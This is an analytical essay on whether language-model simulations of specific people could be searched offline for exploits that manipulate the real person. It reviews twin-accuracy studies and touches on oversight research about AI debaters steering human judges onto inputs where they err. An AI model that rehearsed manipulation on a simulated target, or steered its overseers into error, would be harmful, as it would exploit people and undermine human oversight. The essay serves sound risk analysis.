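# Simulating specific people with language models as a substitute for testing the real person

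## What would testing a simulation instead of the person achieve?

A digital twin of a person is a language model given data about that person, such as a long interview or a set of survey answers, and asked to respond as they would. The real person is the twin's original. Social scientists and market researchers build twins mainly to try out questions and forecast opinions without going back to people each time.

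A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Prompting it means giving it some text, usually with instructions, for it to continue. If the prompt contains a transcript of someone talking about their life, followed by a question and a request to answer as that person, the model answers in that person's manner. Researchers have done this with interviews of 1,052 people.

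Twins could also be used outside surveys, to manipulate the people they simulate. Until now, anyone who wanted to manipulate a particular person has had to work on that person directly, which is clumsy. With a good enough twin, they could practise on it thousands of times, then approach the real person once, using whatever had worked best. Whether this is realistic depends on how good the twins are and on how people differ from one another.

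### Exploits, shared and personal

An exploit is an input that gets a person to believe or choose something by a route they would reject if they understood it. "Input" covers anything the person reads, hears or sees. A sound argument that changes somebody's mind is not an exploit, however effective it is, because the person can look back at how it worked and not object. Most persuasion experiments therefore don't measure exploits, since researchers record whether people changed their beliefs or choices but seldom ask whether they would object to what changed them.

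Some exploits are universal, meaning that they work on most people. The Müller-Lyer illusion is a harmless example. It shows two lines of the same length, one ending in arrowheads and the other in fins that spread outwards, and most viewers judge the line with the spreading fins to be longer. They drop this belief as soon as they measure the lines with a ruler.

A woman might have believed since childhood that seven eights are 58. If a bill charges her £58 for seven £8 chairs, she won't notice the mistake even if she checks, though almost anyone else who checked would. The bill is an individual-specific exploit because it works on one person through her peculiarities and fails on most others.

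An exploit can also work on a sizeable group without being universal. If a whole school year learned from the same misprinted book, the bill works on all of them, so someone looking for it could test it on any of them. Searching for such an exploit is much like searching for a universal one.

### Why search on a real person gets nowhere

Suppose some input would work on a particular man, but the only way to find it is by trial and error. Each trial takes up some of his time and changes him slightly, because he remembers it. After a few odd approaches he may grow suspicious, and his behaviour from then on is a poor guide to how he would have behaved before. Nobody can return him to the exact state he was in before a trial, as is routinely done with software.

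Suppose, to use a made-up figure, that one candidate input in 5,000 would work on the man. At one trial a day, the searcher would need nearly fourteen years on average to find it, even if the man never noticed anything. If the input would work on most people, the searcher can instead show each of the 5,000 candidates to twenty strangers. That takes 100,000 people, each of whom sees only one candidate and has nothing to compare it with. Large websites test headlines in much the same way. This method is useless for finding the £58 bill, because the woman is probably not in the sample, and if she is, her one payment looks like noise among all the complaints.

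Her brother may already know about the seven eights. Spouses, salesmen and con artists all have rough mental models of other people and rehearse against them. But rehearsing this way is slow, and the model's accuracy is limited by how well they know the person.

Writing on AI safety seldom mentions that a person cannot be reset, but *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), does. It discusses debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge who could not settle it alone. Earlier trials with human debaters had shown that a dishonest debater could win by using ambiguous language. The proposed remedy was cross-examination, which puts questions to a copy of the debater from an earlier point in the argument, so that the debater cannot change what it meant to suit what came later. This relies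 on snapshots of a mental state that, as UK AISI puts it, "cannot be fully replicated with humans". AI debaters do not have this limitation. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the same institute, describes a protocol that takes a snapshot of one debater, queries it, and returns to the snapshot before each further query.

For the experimenters this is a nuisance. For anybody who might be a target it is a protection, and nobody had to design it.

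### What a twin would change

Offline search means trying many candidate inputs on a model of the target without contacting the target. A twin suits this well because prompting a language model doesn't change its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so deleting the conversation and starting again fully resets it. Copies can also run in parallel. The search then takes as long as the computers need instead of fourteen years, and the real person doesn't find out about it.

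Being able to reset a twin has two further benefits. The first is repetition. A person asked a question once gives one answer, which may depend on incidental circumstances. A searcher can ask a twin the same question a hundred times from the same starting state and count how often each answer comes back, which helps distinguish an input that works 60 per cent of the time from one that works 40 per cent. The twin's answers may not vary in the same way as the person's, however. The second benefit is that a searcher can rewind a conversation. If an exchange with a twin goes wrong at the tenth turn, the searcher can keep the first nine and try a different tenth, which isn't possible with a live person.

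Other fields already search this way. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of UK AISI, told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how researchers can build a stand-in for a complicated physical system and experiment on it "purely in silico". His interviewer objected that some predicted shapes fail when tested in an organism. Irving agreed, but said AlphaFold often gives some indication of where it is likely to be wrong. Twins offer a similar way to experiment and are open to the same objection, but they may not indicate where they are likely to be wrong.

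A commenter under *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that anyone who can simulate another mind with high fidelity can run many arguments past it and see which work, making persuasion "an optimisation problem". Another participant thought minds were messier than that, because persuasion also depends on who is speaking, and cult leaders have relied on drugs, social pressure and power games that no list of arguments captures. But the same participant conceded having no real argument against simulating someone and keeping what works. This concession is limited because the original claim assumed a high-fidelity simulation.

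### The worry in AI safety writing

Most of the thinking behind this worry concerned people in a different role, as judges of what AI systems produce. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, a forum essay from 2014, describes a hypothetical AI that designs future worlds for human inspection, some of them built to look wonderful but be terrible. Even without a scheming AI, an unconstrained search for whatever people like best could land on such a world if one is among the options. According to the essay, satisficing, which means stopping at the first option that is good enough, does not carry the same danger, so the problem comes from how hard one searches.

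Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI safety for many years, gave the argument its general form in 2018. Machine-learning systems are known to fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly altered to cause an error, and under distributional shift, when inputs differ from the training data. Dai saw no reason to expect human values and judgement to be free of either weakness. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes an early description of humans as badly designed AIs that have passed their tests only on "a very narrow distribution of inputs".

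Dai came to think that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, with bad behaviour all around it. If he is right, exploits are plentiful, and the difficulty is getting a person far enough from ordinary life to encounter one. He had earlier thought of human failings as something like software bugs, rare faults in a system that mostly works. In that case, most candidate inputs would do nothing, and someone searching for exploits would need a great many trials.

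Other alignment researchers objected. One thought the analogy was weaker than it seems, because people have explicit reasoning and some sense of what they do and don't know, which ought to let them notice when an input is trying to trick them. This researcher accepted that quick value judgements may well fail in unfamiliar surroundings, but argued that human reasoning has already coped with surroundings nothing like those it evolved in. Dai replied that extremely persuasive but wrong arguments are adversarial examples for reasoning. He agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other, but thought the check might often work well enough against other humans and still fail under heavier optimization, since both can err in the same direction and either can override the other.

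A second researcher accepted that people have inputs on which they behave badly, but asked what the analogy with software added when the remedies look so different. A third asked how a person's values could be wrong by their own standards. The definition of an exploit avoids this problem because the test is whether the person would reject the route once they understood it.

Dai seems right that such inputs exist, but he didn't measure how common they are. He offered only an analogy with systems that differ from people in obvious ways. The point about checks does apply directly to twins, though. Much of what protects people works over time, such as sleeping on a decision, asking a friend, or growing wary after a bad experience. Someone searching for such inputs on a twin meets none of these protections unless the simulation includes them.

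*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* puts Dai's concern into mathematics. It models the human judge as a function H that takes a question x and returns a probability distribution over answers, since people are not perfectly consistent. It assumes that H is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions drawn from μ, the distribution of questions that people normally meet. But AI debaters trained to win may steer the judge towards what the post calls an "alien distribution", made up mostly of questions that H gets wrong. With ε at one in a thousand, a judge who is right 99.9 per cent of the time in ordinary life could still be wrong every time in the debate.

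This concern now appears in ordinary institutional research. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that when AI agents do safety research and people review it, optimization concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

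Nearly all of this literature on human judges is about errors that people share. UK AISI lists "idiosyncratic priors" beside systematic biases as a source of bad judgements, but someone training an AI can pool many raters so that their quirks cancel. Someone building a twin wants to capture those quirks. The literature therefore supports the idea that a hard search finds human weaknesses, but offers much less support for the idea that it can find a particular person's weaknesses.

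### What would have to be true

*Levels of superpersuasion*, another forum post, ranks degrees of persuasive power from below human level to total control of behaviour, and gives several reasons to think total control is out of reach. A brain may be chaotic, like weather, or require too much computation to simulate. Too little information may pass in and out of a person to build the model or to control them. The post grants that someone who knows an AI system's weights can construct innocent-looking inputs that produce a chosen output, and that some string of words might in principle do the same to a person. It leaves open whether anyone could find such a string and deliver it in a normal conversation.

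The objections about chaos and computing power are sound against total control, but offline search needs only a twin that ranks candidate inputs better than guesswork would, which is far less than a working brain. Similarly, forecasters can't predict the weather on a given day next summer, but they can predict that July will be warmer than January. The objection about information is harder to answer. The post compares two computers that show the same pixels while one runs Linux and the other Windows, so an attack on one generally fails on the other. An interview is something like the pixels, because a twin may match everything the person said in two hours but produce those answers by a different process.

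So an offline search on a twin can find something that works on the real person, and that testing strangers couldn't have found, only if three conditions hold.

The twin must capture what is peculiar to the person. If it answers like a typical woman of her age, town and politics, a search on it will find what works on such women, and trials on a few hundred of them would have done as well. An interview about her life seems unlikely to reveal the seven eights. People also may not differ enough for this to matter. *Levels of superpersuasion* offers the guess that going from about 100 "profiles" to true individual tailoring would make little difference. If so, even a perfect twin would add little to what advertisers can already do by sorting people into groups.

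The twin must also react to influence as the person does, and knowing the person's opinions doesn't guarantee this. A twin might correctly report that a man opposes a new bypass, then be persuaded by an argument that would only have annoyed him, or resist one that would have persuaded him. *Slightly super persuasion will do* reports a sceptical friend's view that humans, unlike software, adapt to new exploits and even to events they simply can't explain. A twin reset before every trial shows none of that adaptation. This matters a good deal if the influence has to last until the following week, but less if the person meets the finished input only once.

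Finally, the twin must stay accurate on the unusual inputs that a search tends to select, and a good average score is weak evidence that it will. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3. After a million training examples, the network made no errors on 10 million test points. Yet most axes of the boundary it had learned between the spheres were in the wrong place, which implies that it would assign some points on each sphere to the other. Random testing missed these points, but a search for errors could have found them.

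In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving gives the example of the board game Go. A program that trains against one fixed, weak opponent soon learns moves that beat that opponent but are otherwise bad, and it then loses horribly to a strong player. In an offline search, the twin is the fixed opponent. Some of the inputs that score best on it will exploit faults in the simulation, and others will exploit real weaknesses of the original, if the twin has captured any. A searcher who never contacts the original has no direct way to tell the two apart.

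## How much of the match is specific to the individual?

A simulation can match most of a person's answers without capturing anything specific to that person, because people answer many questions alike. For example, nearly everyone enjoys holidays more than ironing. A language model learns these shared preferences from its training text, so it gets a stranger's answers roughly right even without an interview.

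Suppose three people rate how much they enjoy three activities, from 0 to 10. Each person's twin is built so badly that it only gives the group's average.

| | Swimming | Holidays | Ironing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Cara | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| All three twins | 7 | 9 | 2 |

The twins are off by 1.3 points on average. The usual accuracy score is 100 per cent minus the average error as a percentage of the scale, so these useless twins score 87 per cent.

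A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Across the three questions, Ann's answers have a correlation of 0.92 with her twin's, and Ben and Cara each have a correlation of 0.97 with their twins, because people and twins alike rate ironing well below the other two. A correlation across people uses one question at a time and shows, for example, whether the people who enjoy swimming most have the twins with the highest swimming answers. Here every twin answers 7, so that correlation cannot be calculated.

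Only the correlation across people shows whether there is any point in using Ann's twin rather than somebody else's. The correlation across questions measures how well the twin ranks inputs for Ann, which is what someone searching on her twin wants to know. But these twins would produce the same ranking for Ben, and so would a poll of strangers.

### Nineteen new studies

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures from a large test. The researchers started with Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and 1,784 did. They preregistered the studies, recording what they would measure before they had the results, and compared people with their digital twins on 164 outcomes.

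Each twin was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, prompted with one person's earlier answers. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model only 14 demographic facts about each person, such as age, income and party, or no information about the person. They also drew answers at random.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
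| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On this measure, a model with no information about the person beats random answers by 0.105. Adding the person's full record, 500 answers that took participants nearly two and a half hours to give, improves the result by only another 0.014. The full record's lead over demographic facts alone, which a short census form could collect, is too small to distinguish from chance.

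The average correlation shows a larger gain, rising from a low base of 0.080 for a model with no personal information to 0.197, which is about as strong as the relation between height and intelligence. The model with no personal information scores above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and its answers changed with the version.

Accuracy can also miss a real improvement. On one outcome, people's sense of lacking control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people of similar background who answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while twins built from full records might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point out, but the second pair puts the two people in the right order. That helps a searcher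 who wants to know which person is more open to something, even if both figures are too high.

The team then tried to explain the weak results with analyses it had not preregistered. The full-record twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal data and of the demographic twins than to those of the people they simulated. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed on average by 0.252 from the real people's answers, 0.175 from the model's and 0.132 from the demographic twins'. The team calls the closeness to the model "insufficient individuation" and the closeness to the demographic twins "stereotyping". The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

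However, part of the gap between twins and people is unavoidable. Two sets of answers from one model share that model's tendencies, whereas a person's answers include carelessness and changes of mind that no twin could predict. To judge the twins fairly, we need to know how much of a person's answer is predictable.

### The parts of an answer

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured this by splitting each answer into four parts:

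answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The item mean is the average human answer to the question. The person signal is how far a person's answers generally lie above or below the average. The person-by-item signal is the remaining stable part of the answer, which is specific to this person on this question. Noise is whatever changes when the same person answers again.

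Ann's three answers average one point above the group's, so her person signal is 1. Her 10 for swimming is therefore the group's average of 7, plus her person signal of 1, plus a remaining 2. That 2 is all person-by-item signal if she would give the same answer next month, but some of it is noise if she had just come back from an unusually good swim.

One round of answers can't separate a person's stable answers to particular questions from noise. Twin-2K-500 asked some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, including a set of 49 that 2,057 people answered both times. With each question's average answer subtracted, 61.2 per cent of the remaining variance was stable and 38.8 per cent was noise. People's general tendency to answer high or low (the person signal) accounted for 6.4 of the 61.2 points, and how they answered particular questions (the person-by-item signal) accounted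 for the other 54.8.

The twins, built this time with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, recovered about a tenth of the person-by-item signal and about a third of the person signal. These figures are the shares of variance in the human signals that a straight-line formula could predict from the twins' answers, so answering consistently too high or too cautiously doesn't lower a twin's score. A tenth of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3.

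People's own earlier answers, which the twins did not have, recovered 58 per cent of the same signal. So people have stable peculiarities in how they answer these questions, and the twins miss most of them. In the 19 new studies, participants answered each question only once, so the noise in their answers is unknown. If it is similar, the full-record twins recovered about 9 per cent of the signal.

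Ahn and colleagues also compared twins with a predictor that ignores the individual and always answers with the average of the other participants. On Twin-2K-500, this predictor's accuracy was 75.56 per cent and the twins' was 72.65 per cent. It also beat the language models' predictions in three other datasets, by between 1.1 and 1.9 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the predictor uses other people's answers to the same question, which the twins did not have. Still, it shows that a score in the seventies requires no information about the individual. The team reviewed 77 papers on simulated respondents. Six of them compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of those six reported this baseline.

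The twins do capture something specific to their originals, but not much. The researchers used the squared correlation to measure how well the twins' departures from the item means tracked their originals' departures. In the new studies it was 4.44 per cent. When the researchers randomly reassigned the twins' answers to other participants 10,000 times, it never rose above 0.036 per cent.

Richer data helped a little, raising the same squared correlation from 0.10 per cent with no personal data to 2.19 per cent with demographics and 4.44 per cent with the full record. Two newer models given the full record, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, reached 2.19 and 2.81 per cent, both below GPT-4.1.

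Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, made the match to individuals worse. Recovery of the person-by-item signal fell from 4.31 to 1.71 points of variance in the new studies, and from 5.67 to 0.52 in Twin-2K-500. In the new studies, the fine-tuned twins' answers to a typical question varied 93 per cent as much as people's, up from 63 per cent before fine-tuning, but the unusual answers went to the wrong people.

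### Where an individual-specific exploit would show up

The same split applies to attempts to influence someone, if each candidate input is treated as a question and the target's reaction as the answer. The effect of an input that works on everyone shows up in the item mean. A person who falls for almost anything has a high person signal and can be fooled without a twin.

By contrast, almost everyone who checks the £58 bill for seven £8 chairs objects to it, and the woman who pays it may be careful with other bills. The item mean and her person signal both predict that she will object, so her payment is person-by-item signal. Any exploit specific to one individual must rely on this kind of signal, but most person-by-item signal is harmless, like Ann's fondness for swimming. A twin could reproduce all of a woman's tastes and still multiply seven by eight correctly when she doesn't.

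It therefore matters which questions the recovered tenth comes from. Ahn and colleagues divided the 49 questions into three sets. The table gives percentage points of the variance within each set after the item means are removed.

| Questions | Stable person-by-item signal | Recovered by the person's earlier answer | Recovered by the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 38.8 | 13.4 |
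| Guesses at public support for those policies | 33.9 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| The other 29 questions | 49.7 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

When the questions asked for people's own policy views, their twins recovered roughly a quarter of the consistent differences between individuals. On the other 29 questions, the twins recovered less than a hundredth, although people differed from one another nearly as consistently and their own earlier answers captured about half of those differences. Most of the 29 questions come from experiments in which each participant saw one of several versions. These experiments are much closer to an attempt to influence someone than policy questions are.

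The twins do better on what people have in common. Across the new studies, the full-record twins' average answer to each question correlated at 0.77 with the average human answer. A searcher who only needs inputs that work on most people might find this useful, but wouldn't need a twin of a particular person.

### Experiments on judgement

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500 to find out whether researchers could replace some human participants with twins and still estimate an effect as precisely. They call this property statistical substitutability. Each experiment compares two groups who saw different versions of a problem. The team subtracted each group's average from its responses and checked whether the remaining differences between twins matched those between the people they simulate.

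Mostly they did not. The median correlation was 0.028, and ten of the twelve were below 0.10. In an experiment on framing, which described the same options in different words, the wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94. Those average effects are similar, but the correlation was 0.003. The strongest correlation, 0.260, came from an experiment in which the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction.

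If twins' answers correlate with people's at *r*, using the twins can reduce the variance of an estimate by at most *r*². Making up for a missing tenth of the participants therefore requires an *r*² above 0.1, or a correlation of about 0.32. All twelve experiments fell short of that. The researchers also hid a tenth of the human answers 500 times for each experiment and tried to compensate with twins, but never succeeded.

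These correlations show only that, among people who saw the same version, the twins barely predicted who would answer high or low. They don't measure who was most swayed by the wording, because each participant saw only one version. A searcher would want to know how one person's answer changes from version to version, which is hard to measure in someone who remembers the version they saw first.

Wang and colleagues suspected that their first test was too harsh, since a person's record may have little to do with framing or sunk costs. So they turned to a study of 1,056 Democrats and Republicans that measured how much each side overestimates the other's hostility. Party membership is obviously relevant to that, but the best of six models, GPT-5.4, still reached an average correlation of only 0.222. Adding a written summary of the person to the prompt brought GPT-5.4's predictions of the average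 gap between the parties closer to the human figures, but made both Qwen models' predictions worse.

### Questionnaires

Personality questionnaires ought to suit twins better, because the questions resemble one another and people answer them consistently. Several studies from 2026 tried them.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, first tested six models on 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500, and accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 per cent. The correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than a random baseline. As the table of Ann, Ben and Cara would suggest, the same twins' correlations across questions were higher, ranging from medium to large.

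The same researchers then had twins complete a questionnaire on the Big Five, the five broad personality traits, and varied the data they gave the twins. The full record worked best. A selection of answers closely related to the traits did nearly as well, while demographics alone did worse. The relevance of the data seems to have mattered more than the quantity.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tests whether models beat a guess of the population average when given a person's text or actual Big Five scores. In many configurations, the answers stayed close to that average or to the model's own default. The paper also separately examines people with unusually low or high scores, for whom a guess near the average is least accurate. It finds clear signs of individual prediction only for some traits and some models, chiefly GPT-4, and warns that a low average error is not evidence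 of individual prediction.

The pattern also appears outside personality. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins from existing survey panels like those market research firms hold. According to Ahn and colleagues, Kinzinger and Hartmann found that a model with no information about the person gets many items right by predicting the most common answer. Kinzinger and Hartmann also describe Psych-201, a benchmark of human behaviour on which prompting an ordinary chat model with a persona did not improve its predictions of individuals.

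Much of this work draws on Twin-2K-500, and therefore on the same people, so these studies are not independent confirmations. But the low correlations also appear outside that dataset. A study by Ana Stojanov, which Ahn and colleagues cite, found average correlations between 0.08 and 0.29, depending on the persona.

### Why interview twins did better

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports contrary results for twins of 1,052 Americans, built from two-hour interviews and surveys. Always picking the most common answer was right 59.3 per cent of the time on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Twins given both the interview and the survey matched 72.8 per cent of answers, and people matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time. The twins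 therefore closed two-thirds of the gap between always picking the most common answer and people's own consistency.

The metric can't account for that result. Here the twins scored 13.5 points higher than a baseline that picks the most common answer, whereas in *Item-Mean Surrogates* they compared poorly with a baseline of this kind. Park and colleagues also repeated the test for insufficient individuation on 200 participants. Demographic twins failed it, agreeing with a twin that had no personal data 75 per cent of the time and with their originals only 61 per cent. Twins with interviews and surveys agreed more often with their originals (73 per cent) than with the twin that had no personal data (64 per cent).

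The paper's personality scores are harder to interpret. Demographic twins reached a correlation of 0.73 on the Big Five, but their average error was 0.65, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone. Demographics can hardly predict personality well enough to produce that correlation, so much of it probably reflects people scoring higher on some traits than on others. With interviews and surveys, the average error fell to 0.47, which is better evidence of a real gain.

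Most of the gain doesn't depend on having the best model. The paper first appeared in 2024, but its current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. It is much newer than any model in the comparisons on the 19 studies and might do better on those too. But Park and colleagues also gave the same interviews and surveys to Qwen3.5-27B, a far smaller open model, and it scored 69.0 per cent.

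Accuracy also doesn't seem to depend much on the quantity of data. Removing a random 80 per cent of the transcript lowered the interview twins' accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Peng and colleagues found that a summary about a tenth as long as the full record worked almost as well.

A better explanation is that the survey questions were closely related to the supplied data. Even after the researchers removed questions that the interview duplicated, the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of those remaining and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. In the 19 new studies, participants answered questions about unfamiliar material, and a personality test taken months earlier may have no bearing on those answers.

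The type of question also matters, though its effect is hard to separate from that of closeness. When Park and colleagues had participants play economic games for real money, no prompted twin predicted their choices appreciably better than the sample average did. The average error was 0.27 to 0.29 for the twins and 0.28 for the sample average, compared with 0.21 for people repeating the games. The twins seem to do best on attitudes, especially political ones. In an American election survey that Ahn and colleagues reanalysed, GPT-3's predictions explained 21 per cent of the differences between people in ideology and 19 per cent in party identification, but almost none in patriotism.

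Peng and colleagues found lower correlations than average on their political outcomes, so political subject matter alone is not enough to produce a high correlation. I think a person's vote may predict their view of a tax, but not whether they would share a particular article.

 

Some of the shortfall comes from information that the records contain and the twins don't use. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to the records behind the twins. For each question, they trained it on some participants' answers and tested it on other participants. The squared correlation between its predictions and people's departures from the item means was 15.35 per cent in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.28 for the twins, and 9.00 compared with 4.44 in the new studies. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tries to close this gap with a system that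 learns which of a person's survey answers should influence which predictions. But 15.35 is only a quarter of the 61.2 per cent that is stable, so either most of a person's peculiarities can't be predicted from 500 answers or the pattern is too complicated for a regression to find.

Access to other people's answers also explains why fine-tuning worked for one team and failed for others. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' answers to the target questions, which raised its accuracy from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that another group had fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments. Its squared correlation was 7.57 per cent on those experiments but 0.73 per cent, lower than an untuned model's, on 40 experiments it had not been trained on.

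A searcher with an unusual input has no such answers to train on, but could collect some by trying the input on strangers. Those answers would help if the target's weakness were linked to something in their record, such as a fear they had mentioned in an interview. They would not help with the £58 bill, because hardly anyone else makes that mistake.

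## Do simulated people respond to influence as their originals do?

Most tests of twins measure whether a twin gives the same answer as its original. Someone who wants to influence the original needs to know how different messages would change that answer. A twin that always overstated a man's support for a new bypass by two points could still pick the more persuasive of two leaflets about it every time.

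This is hard to check on one person, because once she has read one message, we can't observe how she would have responded to a different one instead. Suppose Dora reads a leaflet saying the bypass would make her street quieter, then rates her support at 6 out of 10. Her simulated twin gets the same leaflet and also answers 6. Given a leaflet promising jobs instead, the twin still answers 6, but Dora would have answered 2, because she distrusts such promises. Someone using the twin to choose a leaflet would conclude that both work equally well. Comparing the twin's answers with Dora's wouldn't reveal the mistake, since she only read the first leaflet.

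Researchers get round this by giving one leaflet to 500 people chosen at random and the other to another 500. With groups that large, personal differences roughly cancel, and the gap between the two averages is the average effect of reading one leaflet rather than the other. Most of the evidence on how twins respond to influence compares averages like these. Twins can match people's average effect exactly even when the twins who change their minds aren't the ones whose originals would.

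### The size of an effect

Psychologists often report an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary within a group. If one leaflet produces an average of 5.6 and the other 5.0, and the standard deviation is 2, then *d* is 0.3.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) repeated five published experiments on their participants and on the twins. They reported the results in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, the first version of their interview study. The table gives Cohen's *d* for each experiment.

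| What the experiment tested | People | Interview twins |
|---|---|---|
| Whether harm looks worse when it seems deliberate | 9.45 | 12.59 |
| Emotional reactions to unfairness | 0.40 | 1.48 |
| Whether outsiders help to settle a conflict | 0.90 | 2.98 |
| Willingness to harm dehumanized people | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| How having power affects trust | 0.33 | 2.97 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.98, but it depends heavily on the first row, where both figures are very large. Without that row, the correlation is about 0.75, based on only four experiments. In the current version of the study, no effect among people exceeds 0.90, and the correlation for twins with both interviews and surveys is 0.92.

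The twins' effects were too large in all five experiments, by anything from a third to nine times. This variation can mislead someone using the twins to choose a message, whereas exaggerating every effect by the same factor would not change which message looked best. In the experiments on conflict and trust, the twins' effects were nearly equal, although one of the human effects was almost three times the other.

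Richer data reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. In the current version, twins with only demographic data overestimated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and twins with interviews and surveys by 4.9. That closes 46 per cent of the gap between the demographic twins and people, though with only five experiments the true figure could plausibly be from 27 to 73 per cent. In the experiment on dehumanization, which had no clear effect on people, demographic twins showed a significant effect and twins with only survey data showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Twins with interviews showed no significant effect, consistent with the result in people.

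An inflated *d* doesn't necessarily mean that twins are easier to sway. If the twins' averages were also 5.6 and 5.0 but their standard deviation was only 0.2, *d* would be 3 instead of 0.3, even though the leaflets had no more effect on the twins' averages than on people's. Park and colleagues attribute part of the improvement from richer data to the twins' more realistic spread of answers.

One of the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues also found that twins put conditions in roughly the right order. The team described one of six online advertising practices to each of about 1,200 people and asked how much it violated their privacy. The twins ranked the practices much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but rated every practice as less of a violation. For the three mildest practices, all 604 twins gave the lowest possible answer, while people's averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.7.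 For the other three, the correlation between individuals and their own twins was close to zero. A company could have used these twins to choose the least objectionable practice overall, but not to find the customers who would object.

### Twins that moved less than people

Companies train language models to follow instructions, so Peng and colleagues tested whether simulated twins would follow them too readily. In the study, 1,001 people and their twins rated their support for a universal basic income, a regular government payment to all citizens, from 0 to 100. They then wrote an argument for the other side and rated their support again. People moved an average of 6.17 points towards the other side, and twins moved 2.80. The researchers accept that a slight difference in wording might explain this gap, since people read which side to argue for and twins had to work it out.

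The changes also varied far more among people (standard deviation 14.80) than among twins (2.43). Some people must have moved a long way, and others must have stayed put or moved in the opposite direction, while most twins shifted by a few points. Dividing each average change by its standard deviation gives 0.42 for people and 1.15 for twins. By that measure the twins look nearly three times as easy to influence, although on average they moved less than half as far. A searcher would most like to find someone who moves 30 points, but hardly any twin can have moved that much.

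People with extreme views changed their views slightly less than moderates did, whereas twins with extreme views changed theirs slightly more. A person's written argument was barely more similar to their own twin's than to a random twin's, scoring 0.19 and 0.18 respectively on a measure of text similarity.

In a second task, participants imagined either a mild situation or a more troubling version of it, then rated their feelings from 1 to 7. The table shows how much the troubling version changed the ratings.

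| Troubling version | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate misses a tight deadline | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| A puzzle is difficult, with time pressure and onlookers | 1.21 | 0.62 |
| A sharp pain in the foot at bedtime, instead of a headache | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Overall the twins reacted less than people did, but they overreacted to the foot. In a third task, which used absurd situations such as being able to smell sounds, the twins' ratings shifted about as much as people's did, but in the opposite direction.

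The same team's study of hiring comes closer to an attempt at influence. The researchers showed 999 people four job advertisements, two of which said that an algorithm would screen applicants. Mentioning the algorithm lowered people's ratings on all eight questions, by between 0.07 and 0.59 points on a seven-point scale. The twins' ratings fell by less than 0.1 points on every question. Peng and colleagues say the twins reproduced the human effect on three of the eight questions, but people hardly reacted on those three either.

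### Effects from the textbook

Park and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both found that twins are hyper-rational, meaning they know more and choose more logically than the people they represent. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer. They also failed to reproduce two well-known biases in human choice, the attraction effect (adding a clearly worse version of a product makes the better version more popular) and the compromise effect (people prefer the middle option to the extremes).

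The twins did show a strong tendency to keep the preselected option in a classic experiment on defaults, but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues think the model had probably absorbed the classic result from its training text. If so, a twin's response to a famous persuasion technique may largely reflect what psychologists have written about the technique, and be weak evidence of how the original person would react. Searching for ways to influence the twin would then tend to turn up techniques already in textbooks.

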